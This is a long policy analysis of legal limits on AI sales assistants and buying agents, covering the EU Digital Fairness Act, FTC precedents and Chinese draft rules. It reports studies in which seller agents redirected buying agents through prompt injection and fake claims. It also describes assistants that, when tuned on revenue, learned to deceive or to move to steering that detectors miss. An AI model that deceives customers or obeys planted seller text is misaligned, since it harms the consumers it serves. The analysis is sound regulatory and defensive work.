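The AI Act regulates model developers separately from system providers. All model developers must tell businesses that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can show that they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon signed, while Meta refused.

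The Code names four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A signatory must work out how its model could cause such harm, test the model, and compare the results with the limits on acceptable risk it set beforehand. It then adds safeguards where necessary and reports to the AI Office.

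Much of that description fits a sales assistant, but ordinary consumer losses probably fall outside it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Upselling doesn't require such capabilities, and the models that learned to manipulate or deceive in the training experiments were small. The definition also requires a significant impact on the EU market, and a loss of €2.4 million at one phone company is far too small to qualify. Its examples concern matters such as public health, security and fundamental rights.

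The case would be stronger if one widely used model steered customers by default. If it powered assistants for 50 million people, with the same price gap and effect as in the example, they would together lose €600 million a year. The developer could still deny that this was "strategic" distortion, since nobody planned it. The AI Office could reasonably ask signatories to test for it anyway, because their tests for political persuasion already involve long conversations with simulated or real people, and adding a shopping task would take little extra work.

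The software firm does not become a model developer by tuning the model. In separate guidelines on general-purpose models, also from July 2025, the Commission suggests that a business takes on a developer's duties if modifying a model uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Tuning a sales assistant uses a tiny fraction of that. Although computing power is a sensible measure of whether a modification has made a model more capable, it is a poor measure of whether the model has become more manipulative.

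### Supplying the means of deception

US law can hold a supplier directly responsible for consumer deception. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a manufacturer sold underwear labelled as wool that was partly cotton. The labels misled consumers, although shopkeepers knew what they meant. The Supreme Court held that a business that gives others the means of deceiving the public is itself a wrongdoer. The FTC has since used this theory, known as "means and instrumentalities", against suppliers that never dealt with a consumer.

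In September 2024 the FTC applied the theory to Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant with a function for writing customer reviews. According to the FTC's complaint, users could type in a few words and get a detailed review containing specifics they had never supplied, and some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC did not identify a fake review that had misled a particular shopper. The final order, in December 2024, barred Rytr from offering any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials.

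Two of the five commissioners dissented. One, Andrew Ferguson, argued that the function had honest uses, such as helping a real customer write a real review, and that a supplier should not be liable merely because someone might misuse its tool. He later became the agency's chairman. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, finding that the complaint had not alleged enough to show a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

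The reversal removed one order but did not change the court precedents, so a later commission could bring such a case again. Ferguson's objection is also weaker against the software firm than it was against Rytr, which sold a tool that became deceptive only when a customer misused it. An assistant tuned to leave out the cheaper plan steers people even when the phone company uses it as the manual describes, which makes it more like the mislabelled underwear. The objection would be strong if the firm sold a neutral assistant and the phone company added the instruction.

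*FTC v. Neovi*, the case about unauthorised cheques, offers a middle course. Neovi's software let people create cheques, but it didn't properly verify that the bank accounts were theirs. Fraudsters used it, and Neovi kept running the service despite many complaints. The appeals court held Neovi liable for its own unfair practice because it had built and operated a system that predictably caused the harm. This reasoning fits a software firm that hosts its assistant and ignores complaints from its clients' customers, even without proof that the firm wanted anyone to be deceived.

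### The assistant as an employee

In its 2026 guidance for businesses that use AI agents, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says a business is responsible for what an agent tells customers, just as it is for what an employee tells them, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA advises businesses to be open about their use of AI, set agents up to comply with consumer law, monitor them, and correct problems quickly.

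This is easy to understand, and customers know whom to complain to. But a company has less control over an AI assistant than over an employee. A shop manager who finds a clerk hiding the cheap plan can tell him to stop. The phone company can tell the assistant to stop too, but the software firm's tuning may override the instruction, and the phone company can't retrain the model. Its practical choices are to complain to the supplier or switch the assistant off.

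A large phone company that uses another firm's AI sales assistant can use its contract to require the supplier to disclose what it rewards the assistant for, allow testing, and pay for any loss. A shop with 500 customers has to accept the supplier's standard terms. British law may help here, because the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act also covers a trader's promotion of another trader's products. The Competition and Markets Authority could argue that this includes a supplier whose assistant sells on behalf of a thousand shops.

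EU lawmakers have considered a similar problem with influencers. Article 11(6) of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require brands to ensure, "contractually or otherwise", that the influencers they hire follow the rules, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. BEUC wants to go further and make influencers, their agencies and the brands jointly liable. Joint liability would suit AI sales assistants better than a duty to secure compliance by contract. An authority could act against either the software supplier or the business using the assistant without first finding out which of them caused the steering, and the two could divide the cost between themselves. The drawback is that a careful business could end up paying for its supplier's tuning if the supplier went bankrupt.

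### Fairness by design and digital professional diligence

The European consumer organisation BEUC asks lawmakers to raise the standard of care by making "fairness by design and by default" part of professional diligence. The phrase follows the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires businesses to build data protection into their systems from the start. For a sales assistant, fairness by design would mean examining the likely effects of its training reward before tuning begins, and fairness by default would mean giving customers neutral advice unless they choose otherwise.

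The default setting matters more than the option to change it, because few people change settings. It is also the part that businesses resist. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered requiring companies to switch off attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to the public consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that consumers opt in to such features. Consultation respondents are not typical consumers, and the figure excludes those who opposed action, so it is weak evidence of public opinion. But the Commission's choice makes consumers responsible for prevention, although they know less about the system than the model developer, the system provider or the business using it.

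In the DSA Observatory's brief, Albert, Sax and Helberger call their stricter duty for traders "digital professional diligence". It would forbid exploiting both digital vulnerability and "digital asymmetry", meaning a business's advantage in information and power over the people who use its service. They would also widen the definition of a commercial practice to include every design and interaction that a consumer meets online. They reason that existing rules address particular decisions, while the harm comes from a business model that sets the company's interests against the user's.

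That diagnosis fits an assistant tuned for revenue, because the conflict of interest is in the reward and affects every conversation. The proposal would also let an authority object to the reward without showing how it affected each sale. But "exploiting asymmetry" is hard to apply, since every seller knows more about its products than its customers do. A drafter would need to specify which advantages sellers may not use, such as information about a customer's state of mind.

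Both proposals have another weakness for AI systems because they impose the duty on the trader. Requiring the phone company to be fair by design achieves little if another business designed its selling system. Either duty should therefore extend to businesses that design selling systems for traders, and should require them to tell their clients what the system was tuned to achieve.

According to Dolejš, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply to traders of any size, and authorities would consider size only when setting penalties. A ban on deception should apply to every trader because it costs nothing to obey, but it is harder to justify requiring every trader to investigate a supplier's software.

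### The same duty drafted three ways

Once drafters have decided who bears the duty, they could word it as a ban on a result: "No business may supply or operate a sales assistant that covertly causes consumers to choose worse deals." Because ignorance is no defence, such a rule gives businesses no reason to avoid finding out what their assistants do. It also will not go out of date when the technology changes.

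Liability for results fails when a business cannot measure or control them. A shop with 500 customers a year could give half of them a neutral assistant and compare the two groups. But after a year, the estimated effect would still be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, so the shop could not tell mild steering from chance. The software firm has enough data but may not know that a client has hidden a plan. Liability for results they cannot see would lead cautious businesses to give up useful assistants without stopping reckless ones.

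Another option is a duty of care: "A business that supplies or operates a sales assistant must take reasonable care to prevent covert steering towards worse deals." What counts as reasonable care would depend on the business's size and role. A court could expect the software firm to examine the reward it uses to train the assistant, and the shop only to pass on complaints.

The weakness of a duty of care is that 50,000 phone customers can lose money even when every company involved has been careful. The phone company may have relied on a reputable supplier, the supplier may have relied on the model developer's documentation, and the developer may have warned that its model makes mistakes. Each can document its precautions. Until courts have decided a few cases, nobody will know how much care is enough. Businesses may also defend themselves by pointing to common practice in an industry where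 tuning for revenue is normal. The 2005 directive limits that defence by measuring diligence against "honest market practice" and good faith, and a new duty should keep those words.

The remaining option is to list the provider's duties: "Before releasing or updating a sales assistant, its provider must compare it with a neutral version, record what it was rewarded for, give that record to deployers, and ensure that the assistant states the price of every plan with the same terms." Businesses can budget for these duties, and an inspector can check compliance in a day.

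A list fails because a system can satisfy every item and still steer people. The assistant could state both prices and then add that some customers find the €16 plan a little basic. Training makes this kind of evasion likely even if nobody plans it, as when the booking assistant switched from lying to discouraging users. Lawmakers can add items to the list, but revising a regulation takes years, far longer than the days needed to retune an assistant.

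Each form of rule suits a different business. The ban on results should fall on the trader, at least for orders to stop the steering, because the trader receives the money and can always switch the assistant off. The duty of care suits the provider, which can investigate causes but can't see everything its clients do. The provider should also have one duty from the list, to hand over a record of what the system was rewarded for, because deployers can't get that record anywhere else. The model developer never sees the plans, so a short list of duties is enough: to test for deception in selling, tell providers the results, and fix faults that providers report.

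## Limits on systems that sell and advise

Even a careful phone company and software firm can disagree about what their assistant may do. Functional limits settle this by restricting what a system does or what a company optimises it for. Five such limits would stop most of the steering in the mobile-plan example and the experiments. An assistant may not favour a product for hidden commercial reasons or make false statements about prices, stock or itself. It also may not use signs of distress, loneliness or debt to sell, or obstruct people who want to refuse, leave or cancel. Fifth, companies may not tune an assistant on sales or the time users spend with it without checking its honesty.

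A company can build a limit into its system at four points. Training changes how the model tends to behave, though never completely. Instructions, the text a deployer gives the model before each conversation, are easy to change, but the model may not follow them if tuning has rewarded something else. An output check is a second program that reads each draft reply and can block or correct it before the customer sees it. The interface is everything around the text, such as buttons and price tables. It is the most dependable of the four, because ordinary software can display a table of both plans beside the chat whatever the model writes.

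### A blacklist written for screens

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act bans manipulative online interfaces, and the ban covers traders that operate an interface as well as those that design one. This matters for AI systems because nobody designs a chatbot's individual replies, but a phone company that uses a chatbot still operates the interface in which they appear.

Besides fake notifications and repeated attempts to reverse a decision, the ten designs that the Act's annex would ban outright include deliberately complicated refusals, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. The European Commission's list also covers false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras. Most of these have an equivalent in conversation:

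| Banned design | On a screen | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of low stock | A red banner reading "only 2 left" | One invented sentence |
| Fake notification | A badge for a message that does not exist | Needs an app, but an assistant could send one to bring a customer back |
| Repeated attempts to reverse a decision | A pop-up that returns after each refusal | The same offer in new words |
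| Complicated refusal | A "no" button behind several menus | A string of questions before the assistant accepts a "no" |
| Refusal presented as the wrong choice | A button reading "No, I like paying more" | Disappointment or concern when the customer declines |
| Pre-ticked extra | A ticked box for insurance | No box, but the assistant could add insurance unless the customer objects |

Only the pre-ticked box really needs a screen. Whether the annex covers the other practices in a chat will depend on its wording. If it describes pop-ups and buttons, a reworded offer in a chat falls outside it, and an authority has to show under the general ban that the practice was likely to manipulate people. Lawmakers can avoid this by describing what happens to the consumer ("asks again after a refusal") instead of the interface component involved.

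The Commission's public consultation covered a design that *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, by Osborne Clarke, describes as giving consumers the false impression that they have no option besides the one the trader prefers. This design matters even more here because it is very close to never mentioning the €16 plan. Parliament and Council should make sure the final list includes it, worded to cover conversations.

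Article 10 would let the Commission add designs to the list by delegated act, which is quicker than amending the law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over this power because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and Council. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power and want it to cover the whole list, including offline practices. The power would be useful for AI systems, but adopting a delegated act still takes longer than retuning an assistant, so the general ban should stay alongside the list.

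### No hidden commercial preference

Customers cannot tell a paid recommendation from an honest one by reading it, so this limit bars a system from letting payment, commission or profit margin determine what it recommends, or how warmly it describes a product, unless it discloses this in the same answer.

EU law already covers part of this for general assistants. Since 2022, the blacklist in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned search results that do not clearly disclose advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. A question about mobile plans typed into ChatGPT is arguably a search query. OpenAI could reply that a paragraph recommending one plan is not a set of search results, and no court has settled the point. The ban also applies only to paid promotion, so it does not cover a shop that promotes its own most profitable product. The proposal is more exact about influencers,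 who would have to use the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration" in each communication, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Lawmakers could require the same words from assistants.

Labels are weak protection when the model itself promotes the labelled product, as it did in the eBook experiment. For a general assistant, keeping advertising separate from the answers works better. The system that writes the answers receives no information about who is advertising, so it cannot favour an advertiser, and other software places labelled advertisements beside the answer.

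Separation between advertising and answers can still fail through tuning. Suppose a company tunes its assistant on total revenue, including clicks on advertisements, and that answers about a weekend trip attract phone advertisements if they mention roaming and none otherwise. Training will then make mentions of roaming more common, even though the model never receives an advertisement. The only outside sign would be that answers had drifted towards subjects that advertisers pay for.

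A shop's own assistant needs a narrower rule that covers only how it chooses among the shop's products, since everyone expects it to sell them. The phone company should remove margins and commissions from the product data and tell the assistant to base recommendations on what the customer has asked for. The company can still call the €20 plan its "featured plan", but not "best for you" if the reason is the margin. The software firm can test this by swapping the commissions on two plans and checking whether recommendations shift to the plan that now has the higher commission.

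### No false statements about price, stock or the system itself

The limit on misleading claims about price and availability has the most legal support, with prohibitions in both EU and US law. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, chose a false "only five left" claim as her example of a dark pattern.

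It is also the easiest to build in, because the company already has a record of the correct information. The model writes the sentence but leaves a gap for the price, and ordinary software fills the gap from the product database. An output check then blocks any reply containing a price, quantity or deadline that the database did not supply. Claims without numbers, such as "better coverage", are harder to handle. The assistant should make that comparison only if a field in the product data supports it.

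Some misleading statements pass every check. For example, a shop that releases phones in batches of five can truthfully say that five are left even when more are in the warehouse, and "These are going fast" contains no number to verify. The company should store the database record with each reply so that an inspector can compare what the assistant said about stock with what was in the warehouse.

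A system can also mislead people about itself by claiming to be human, to be independent, or to use and love the product it is selling. The AI Act's transparency rules address the claim to be human, as does a California law in force since 2019, which forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. The claim to be independent probably costs consumers more, because people follow advice they believe is neutral, while hardly anyone pays extra because they think they are chatting with a person. A rule should explicitly name false claims of independence.

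An assistant can leave out a cheaper plan without stating a false figure, so this limit needs to be paired with the duty to quote any cheaper plan on the same terms. Software can look up that plan's price and add it to the reply. If the assistant then disparages the €16 plan, the output check can test the claim against the product data, which show that the plans are identical.

### No use of distress, loneliness or debt to sell

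An assistant has to recognise distress to respond decently to it, so the limit should apply to how a company uses signs of distress, not to recognising them. A workable rule would let the assistant respond to signs of hardship by recommending something cheaper, waiting, or suggesting that the customer talk to a person, but not by recommending something more expensive or pressing for a quicker decision.

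This also answers much of the serious objection that strict limits deprive consumers of useful personalisation. A bank's assistant that notices repeated overdraft charges can suggest an account without them. A rule against any use of signs of debt would prohibit that suggestion, but the directional version allows it. The directional version also allows the Swiss roaming recommendation, because the customer mentioned her trips and the assistant did not infer a weakness from them. Consumers would still miss some useful suggestions, since an isolated customer might enjoy a bigger calling package but the assistant would have to wait until he asked about calls.

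Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) lists, among the problems behind the Commission's proposal, targeted advertising that exploits personal problems, financial difficulties or negative mental states. Taylor Wessing (2026) indicates that respondents to the consultation supported controls on targeting vulnerable people. The published text nevertheless lacks the general ban on such advertising that the impact assessment favoured.

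The remaining limits are narrow. Article 12 forbids traders to aim advertising based on profiling at people they are reasonably certain are minors. It also forbids such advertising to anyone if it uses the GDPR's sensitive categories of data, such as health, beliefs and sexual orientation. Article 13 covers personalised prices that are likely to harm minors or vulnerable people. Meineck (2026) points out in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* that advertisers could still sort adults by whether they are poor, shop compulsively or think of themselves as losers, categories the industry has used. Ströbele Romero reports that a Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a lawful business model.

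The gaps are easy to see in a single conversation. A customer mentions that she is behind on her rent. The assistant has learned that worried customers rarely compare prices, so it offers her only the €20 plan.

- Debt is not a sensitive category under the GDPR, so Article 12 does not apply. Depression would be, because it concerns health, and the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if they reveal such a fact only indirectly. Loneliness is probably not.
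- Both plans have a fixed public price. The assistant personalised which plan she heard about, and Article 13 covers only the price itself.
- The trader must know that she is vulnerable. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, neither article obliges traders to process extra data to find out.

The knowledge requirement works when a trader keeps a database with a column marked "in debt". A language model can react to the sentence about the rent without anyone recording anything, so the phone company could truthfully deny knowing. Lawmakers should apply both articles whenever a system's offers depend on signs of vulnerability, whether or not the trader has stored them. They should also restore the missing ban and extend it from advertisements to recommendations, because it is doubtful that a reply from a shop's own assistant counts as advertising.

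The AI Act offers limited help because it defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data. The definition covers an assistant that detects stress in a caller's voice, and the deployer has to tell callers about the emotion recognition, but it does not cover an assistant that detects stress in typed messages.

This limit is hard to build in because the customer's worry is in the same sentences as her request, so an engineer can't simply remove it like a column in a database. One solution is to divide the work. One model talks to the customer and fills in a short form with the data volume, countries visited and maximum price. A separate program, which never receives the conversation, uses the form to choose the plans. This protects the choice of offer better than its timing, since the first model still decides when to bring the subject up. The system has failed if two customers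 with the same form, one calm and one upset, get different offers or hear of a deadline at different moments.

### Truthful selling and the US Constitution

In the United States, this limit faces a First Amendment objection that the ban on false statements does not. The amendment protects truthful advertising, and a statement about a real deadline is true even if the customer hearing it is stressed.

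Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a government may restrict truthful commercial speech about lawful activity only if it has a substantial interest and the restriction directly advances that interest and goes no further than necessary. The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is a harder precedent for drafters. Vermont had barred drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to target their marketing but let others use the same records. The Supreme Court struck the law down, partly because it singled out marketers and the state did not argue that their marketing was misleading. A rule that barred only sellers from using inferences about a consumer's stress would resemble Vermont's law.

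But the Court has upheld some limits on how lawyers solicit clients. In *Ohralik* (1978), a lawyer visited an eighteen-year-old in hospital after a car crash and offered to represent her. The Court upheld his punishment because pressing someone in that condition for an immediate decision, in person, creates a risk that a printed advertisement does not. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), it upheld a rule that made lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims. But in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), it rejected Florida's ban on accountants approaching potential clients in person, because the state had no evidence of harm and the clients were mostly experienced in business.

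A sales assistant that detects distress and immediately makes an offer is more like a lawyer soliciting an accident victim in the hospital than an accountant soliciting business clients. A US rule against this therefore has a fair chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge if it covers specific customer states, such as distress, restricts the timing and choice of offers without banning the information itself, and is supported by evidence. A general ban on "exploiting vulnerabilities" would probably be struck down. The experiments provide some of the needed evidence, but none of them tested distressed customers who were spending their own money.

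Required labels are less vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state may require businesses to disclose plain facts if this reasonably serves to prevent deception. New York relied on that principle for a law requiring sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used personal data to set a price, and a federal judge rejected a retail association's challenge in October 2025. Labels are therefore the remedy that US law most readily allows, but the eBook experiment found the least support for them.

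### No obstruction of refusing, leaving or cancelling

Once a customer has said no, the assistant may not repeat the offer in other words, express disappointment or ask for reasons. It says goodbye when the customer does, and starts the cancellation when the customer wants to cancel.

EU law treats disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract or switching supplier as a sign of an aggressive practice. Since June 2026, it has also required traders that conclude contracts online to provide a clear function for withdrawing during the cooling-off period. The European Commission plans for the proposed Act to let consumers cancel online in a few clicks and give them a right to reach a human. In the United States, a federal statute on online subscriptions requires "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges.

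A limit of "a few clicks" suits screens, so cancelling by chat needs a limit on turns instead. For example, the assistant could be allowed one question to confirm the customer's identity and one to confirm the decision. It should then be allowed to make a single offer to keep the customer, because many customers get their best price by threatening to leave, and a complete ban on such offers would take that away.

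This limit is most safely enforced outside the model. An always-visible cancel button linked to an ordinary form works even if the assistant has learned to stall. When customers type their request instead, a small classifier can detect it and send them to the same form. The classifier will miss some requests. "I've had enough of this" may be a cancellation or a complaint about the signal, and an assistant tuned on retention will tend to treat it as a complaint. The failure appears in the records as a growing number of turns between the first request and the completed cancellation, or as customers having to repeat themselves.

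Article 17 also addresses products that are hard to stop using. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a September 2026 proposal on protecting children online, are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. The KIDS Act would forbid such features for children. For adults, Article 17 relies mainly on an option to turn them off. The article extends to features that a company did not design to encourage compulsive use, if the company could reasonably foresee that they would. That would include a companion app that has learned to delay goodbyes without anyone designing it to.

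Critics object that an off switch leaves users to turn the features off themselves. Ströbele Romero reports that Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, wants the features off by default, and that Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the file for the Greens, predicts another "stupid cookie banner". Commissioner Virkkunen replied that many adults like such features, and gave the example of streaks in exercise or language apps, which count consecutive days of practice.

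Virkkunen is right about streaks. People can see a streak, understand what it is for and decide whether they want it. But nobody would knowingly turn on a setting called "delay me when I try to leave". Lawmakers should ban features that no informed person would choose, and use switches for features that some would.

Even then, a switch assumes that the feature is a separate component. Software can stop autoplay with one line of code, but a chatbot's habit of ending each reply with a tempting question comes from its training. Turning that habit off requires different instructions or a differently tuned model, and somebody has to check that the behaviour stops. As for the banners, *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026), from the US digital rights group EFF, suggests a remedy for a similar problem. Browsers and phones would automatically send a signal that rejects tracking, and the law would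 treat overriding it as unfair. The same signal could carry a refusal of addictive features, so that people would choose once rather than in every app.

### No tuning on sales or time without a check on honesty

Unlike the first four limits, which restrict an assistant's behaviour, this one restricts how a company tunes it. A company may tune an assistant on revenue, conversions, session length or approval only if it compares the tuned version with a neutral one before release and finds no increase in deception, omission or pressure.

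"Tuning" has to cover more than training. If the phone company writes twenty versions of the assistant's instructions, tries each on customers and keeps the one that sells most, it has optimised the assistant for sales without changing the model. That version may sell most because its wording happens to make the assistant vague about the €16 plan. A rule limited to training would not cover this, and small businesses are more likely to experiment with instructions than to train a model.

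An obvious way to build in honesty is to subtract a penalty for each violation from the training score. Suppose that a form of steering earns g per customer, an automatic detector catches it with probability p, and each detection costs the penalty λ. Training stops rewarding the steering when

λ × p > g

In the mobile-plan example, steering moves a quarter of customers to a plan that costs €48 a year more, so g is €12. If the detector catches 40% of cases, the penalty must exceed €30 to outweigh the gain. But if the detector never catches a certain kind of steering, p is zero and no penalty is large enough. Training therefore moves the assistant from detectable to undetectable steering, as happened with the booking assistant.

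Changing what the score measures is better than adding penalties to it. The software firm could contact a sample of customers after three months, show them both plans side by side and ask whether they would make the same choice again. If the assistant is scored on those answers, hiding the cheaper plan won't raise its score. The method is slow and costs more than counting sales, and it relies on customers being honest about a mistake they may not like to admit.

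No current EU rule forbids tuning on revenue as such; under the AI Act and consumer law, only its effects matter. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) would go further by requiring services to keep design logs, run fairness tests and complete impact assessments for systems that influence decisions, and by giving regulators access to optimisation data. An assistant's design log would record each change to the score or the instructions, the reason for it and the result of the honesty check. This record would be needed to establish why the assistant stopped mentioning the €16 plan in June.

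Article 29 of the Digital Fairness Act, which bans undermining compliance with Chapter III, could support this limit. Sibony and colleagues include interface design in the conduct it covers. A clear case is a company that provides the required off switch but has its chatbot talk people out of using it. A less clear case is a software firm that installs an output check and then tunes the assistant for revenue with the check running. The training will steer the assistant toward whatever raises revenue and passes the check. This undermines the rule even though nobody intends to get round it, and lawmakers could say in a recital that such retuning counts. The article protects only the duties in Chapter III, so it does not cover evasion of the general ban on unfair practices.

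### What companies and China require

Some AI companies have voluntarily adopted parts of these limits. In its advertising principles, published in January 2026, OpenAI promised to keep advertisements out of ChatGPT's answers, keep conversations private from advertisers, and not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It also said it would keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as mental health, which is a simple version of the limit on distress. The late 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, barred models from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI as goals of their own.

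These commitments would do little to protect the phone company's customers. The advertising principles apply to OpenAI's own product, and the upselling clause to its own revenue. A phone company that builds on the model gives it a commercial goal through its instructions, which take priority over the user's wishes within the limits OpenAI sets.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows businesses to restrict what Claude does for users but not to turn it against them. Whatever a business instructs, Claude should not deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human or manipulate them against their interests, for example through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions. The constitution also has a useful test for drafters: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.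 Anthropic's separate usage policy binds the businesses themselves, forbidding fraudulent and predatory practices and requiring customer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. In February 2026, the company said Claude would stay free of advertising.

It is less clear whether an instruction to recommend the €20 plan turns Claude "against" a customer. Businesses ordinarily promote their own products, and a model that sees only the €20 plan cannot tell that a better one is missing. Published principles also don't prove how a model will behave, since the leading models obeyed their instructions in the eBook experiment.

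Such promises do have some legal force. If a company breaks a public commitment that customers rely on, an authority can treat the commitment as a misleading statement under EU or US law. But the company can withdraw the commitment before acting against it.

China has taken a different approach, with rules for services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would prohibit providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. Providers could not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. They would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a companion service would have to end the conversation promptly when a user asked to leave, whether with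 a button or in words. (A company that runs such a service in China should check the draft's wording against any later text.)

For the companion app that uses a hook to keep people from leaving, the exit rule is better than anything in the EU proposal, because it is written for conversation and doesn't require proof that users' decisions were distorted. The phone company's assistant would probably fall outside the measures, since it sells plans and does not offer companionship. The draft also expects providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence so that they can intervene, which means collecting information that a seller could misuse. A European version would need to keep that information away from the part of the system that makes offers.

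### Rewriting the phone company's instructions

The phone company's original instructions were short: push the €20 plan, and mention the €16 plan only when customers ask. A version that respects the limits could read:

1. When a customer asks about plans, give both prices in your first answer, €16 and €20 a month, and say that the data allowance, network and contract terms are the same.
2. If the customer asks which plan to take, recommend the cheapest one that meets the needs they have stated.
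3. Give only prices, stock levels and deadlines that come from the product database. If it has no answer, say that you don't know.
4. Say at the start that you are an AI system working for this company. Never claim to be independent or to have used a product.
5. Mention a deadline to everyone who is considering the offer it applies to, or to nobody.
6. Never use signs of stress, loneliness or money trouble to make an offer larger or sooner. If a customer says that money is short, point out the cheapest suitable plan.
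7. When a customer declines an offer, do not raise it again unless they do. When they say goodbye, say goodbye and ask nothing.
8. When a customer wants to cancel, open the cancellation form immediately. You may mention one alternative after they have confirmed.

The assistant cannot carry out the fifth instruction alone, because it handles each conversation separately and has no access to what it told other customers. The company should have its software show the deadline next to the price. The software should also show the comparison from the first instruction, in case the software firm's tuning overrides the written instruction. The company should also ask the firm for a version tuned on something other than revenue, because otherwise the training will work against these instructions in every conversation.

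They will also cost the company money. Customers who know that the plans are identical have little reason to pay €4 more, so the €20 plan's share of sales may fall below the 20% it had without steering. The company can withdraw the plan or add something worth €4 a month, such as roaming in Switzerland.

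## Limits on agents that buy for consumers

A buying agent can sign a customer up for the €20 plan without her approval, whereas a sales assistant can only push her to sign up. The agent can also save her money, because software can compare every tariff on the market in minutes and most people never will. She would lose much of that benefit if a rule made her approve everything, so a drafter has to decide when an agent may act alone.

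### Commissions and manipulated agents

Suppose a consumer asks an agent to find her a mobile plan, and it buys one for €20 a month although an identical plan was available for €16. The phone company may be paying the agent's provider a commission on the more expensive plan. Or the provider may take no money from sellers, but text on the phone company's website steered the agent away from the cheaper plan. She loses €48 a year in both cases.

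Payments to an agent's provider and manipulation of the agent by sellers need different rules. A provider knows who pays it, so a duty to disclose payments is easy to apply. But it doesn't know what every seller has put on every page, and it is also a victim when a seller manipulates its agent, so a rule against that manipulation has to bind the seller.

### How easily sellers manipulate agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. They search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The first experiments used 100 customer agents, 300 business agents and invented data about businesses such as Mexican restaurants.

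In the manipulation tests, a business tried to win orders with fake awards, false claims of many happy customers, or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. It also tried prompt injection, planting text that the agent treats as an instruction. This can work because a language model receives its user's request and the seller's text as one stream of words. When the business used prompt injection, agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models sent it all their payments. The two small models also paid it more when it only claimed awards or popularity. Only the most aggressive injections worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none of the tactics worked on Claude Sonnet 4.

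Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as better quality. A ban on deceiving agents wouldn't prevent this, because it involves no dishonesty. The provider has to fix it, for example by making the agent wait for several offers and compare them in random order.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested agents in a mock online shop called ACES. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels, so they could attribute changes in what the agents bought to those features. The agents responded to prices and ratings in the same direction as people do, though by very different amounts. All of them favoured the top row, but different models favoured different columns. The agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to choose those the shop endorsed.

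Labels may therefore protect people who use agents better than they protected the readers in the eBook experiment. But this gives sellers a reason to put the label where people will see it but software won't read it. It also makes endorsements valuable, since a shop can put its own badge on the products that earn it the most. The researchers found that a seller could win a substantial share of the market by making small changes to a product description, aimed at what the agents responded to.

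Dark patterns designed for people also work on agents. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang tested this in *DECEPTICON* (2025) with 700 web tasks, 100 of them on real sites. The dark patterns steered agents to the outcome the designer wanted in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and those that reasoned longer were more susceptible, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

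All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and no consumer lost money in any of them. Newer models probably resist crude injections better. The differences between models matter more than any single rate, because they show that providers could avoid some of the harm with technology they can already buy.

A provider can also reduce the risk by dividing the agent's work. One model reads the sellers' pages and only fills in the form, and a separate program that never sees the pages picks the plan. Instructions planted in the pages then can't reach that program directly. A seller could still trick the model into copying a wrong figure, so the program should check the figures again at checkout, before payment.

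### Whom the agent acts for

Amazon's case against Perplexity raised the question of whom a buying agent acts for. According to Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*, Amazon argued that Perplexity's Comet agent breached Amazon's terms of use by finding and buying items for users. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction in March 2026 and vacated it five months later on the ground that the user is the one accessing Amazon's systems. Legal 500 finds a comparable premise in the proposed Digital Fairness Act, under which an agent following a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer and consumer law still applies.

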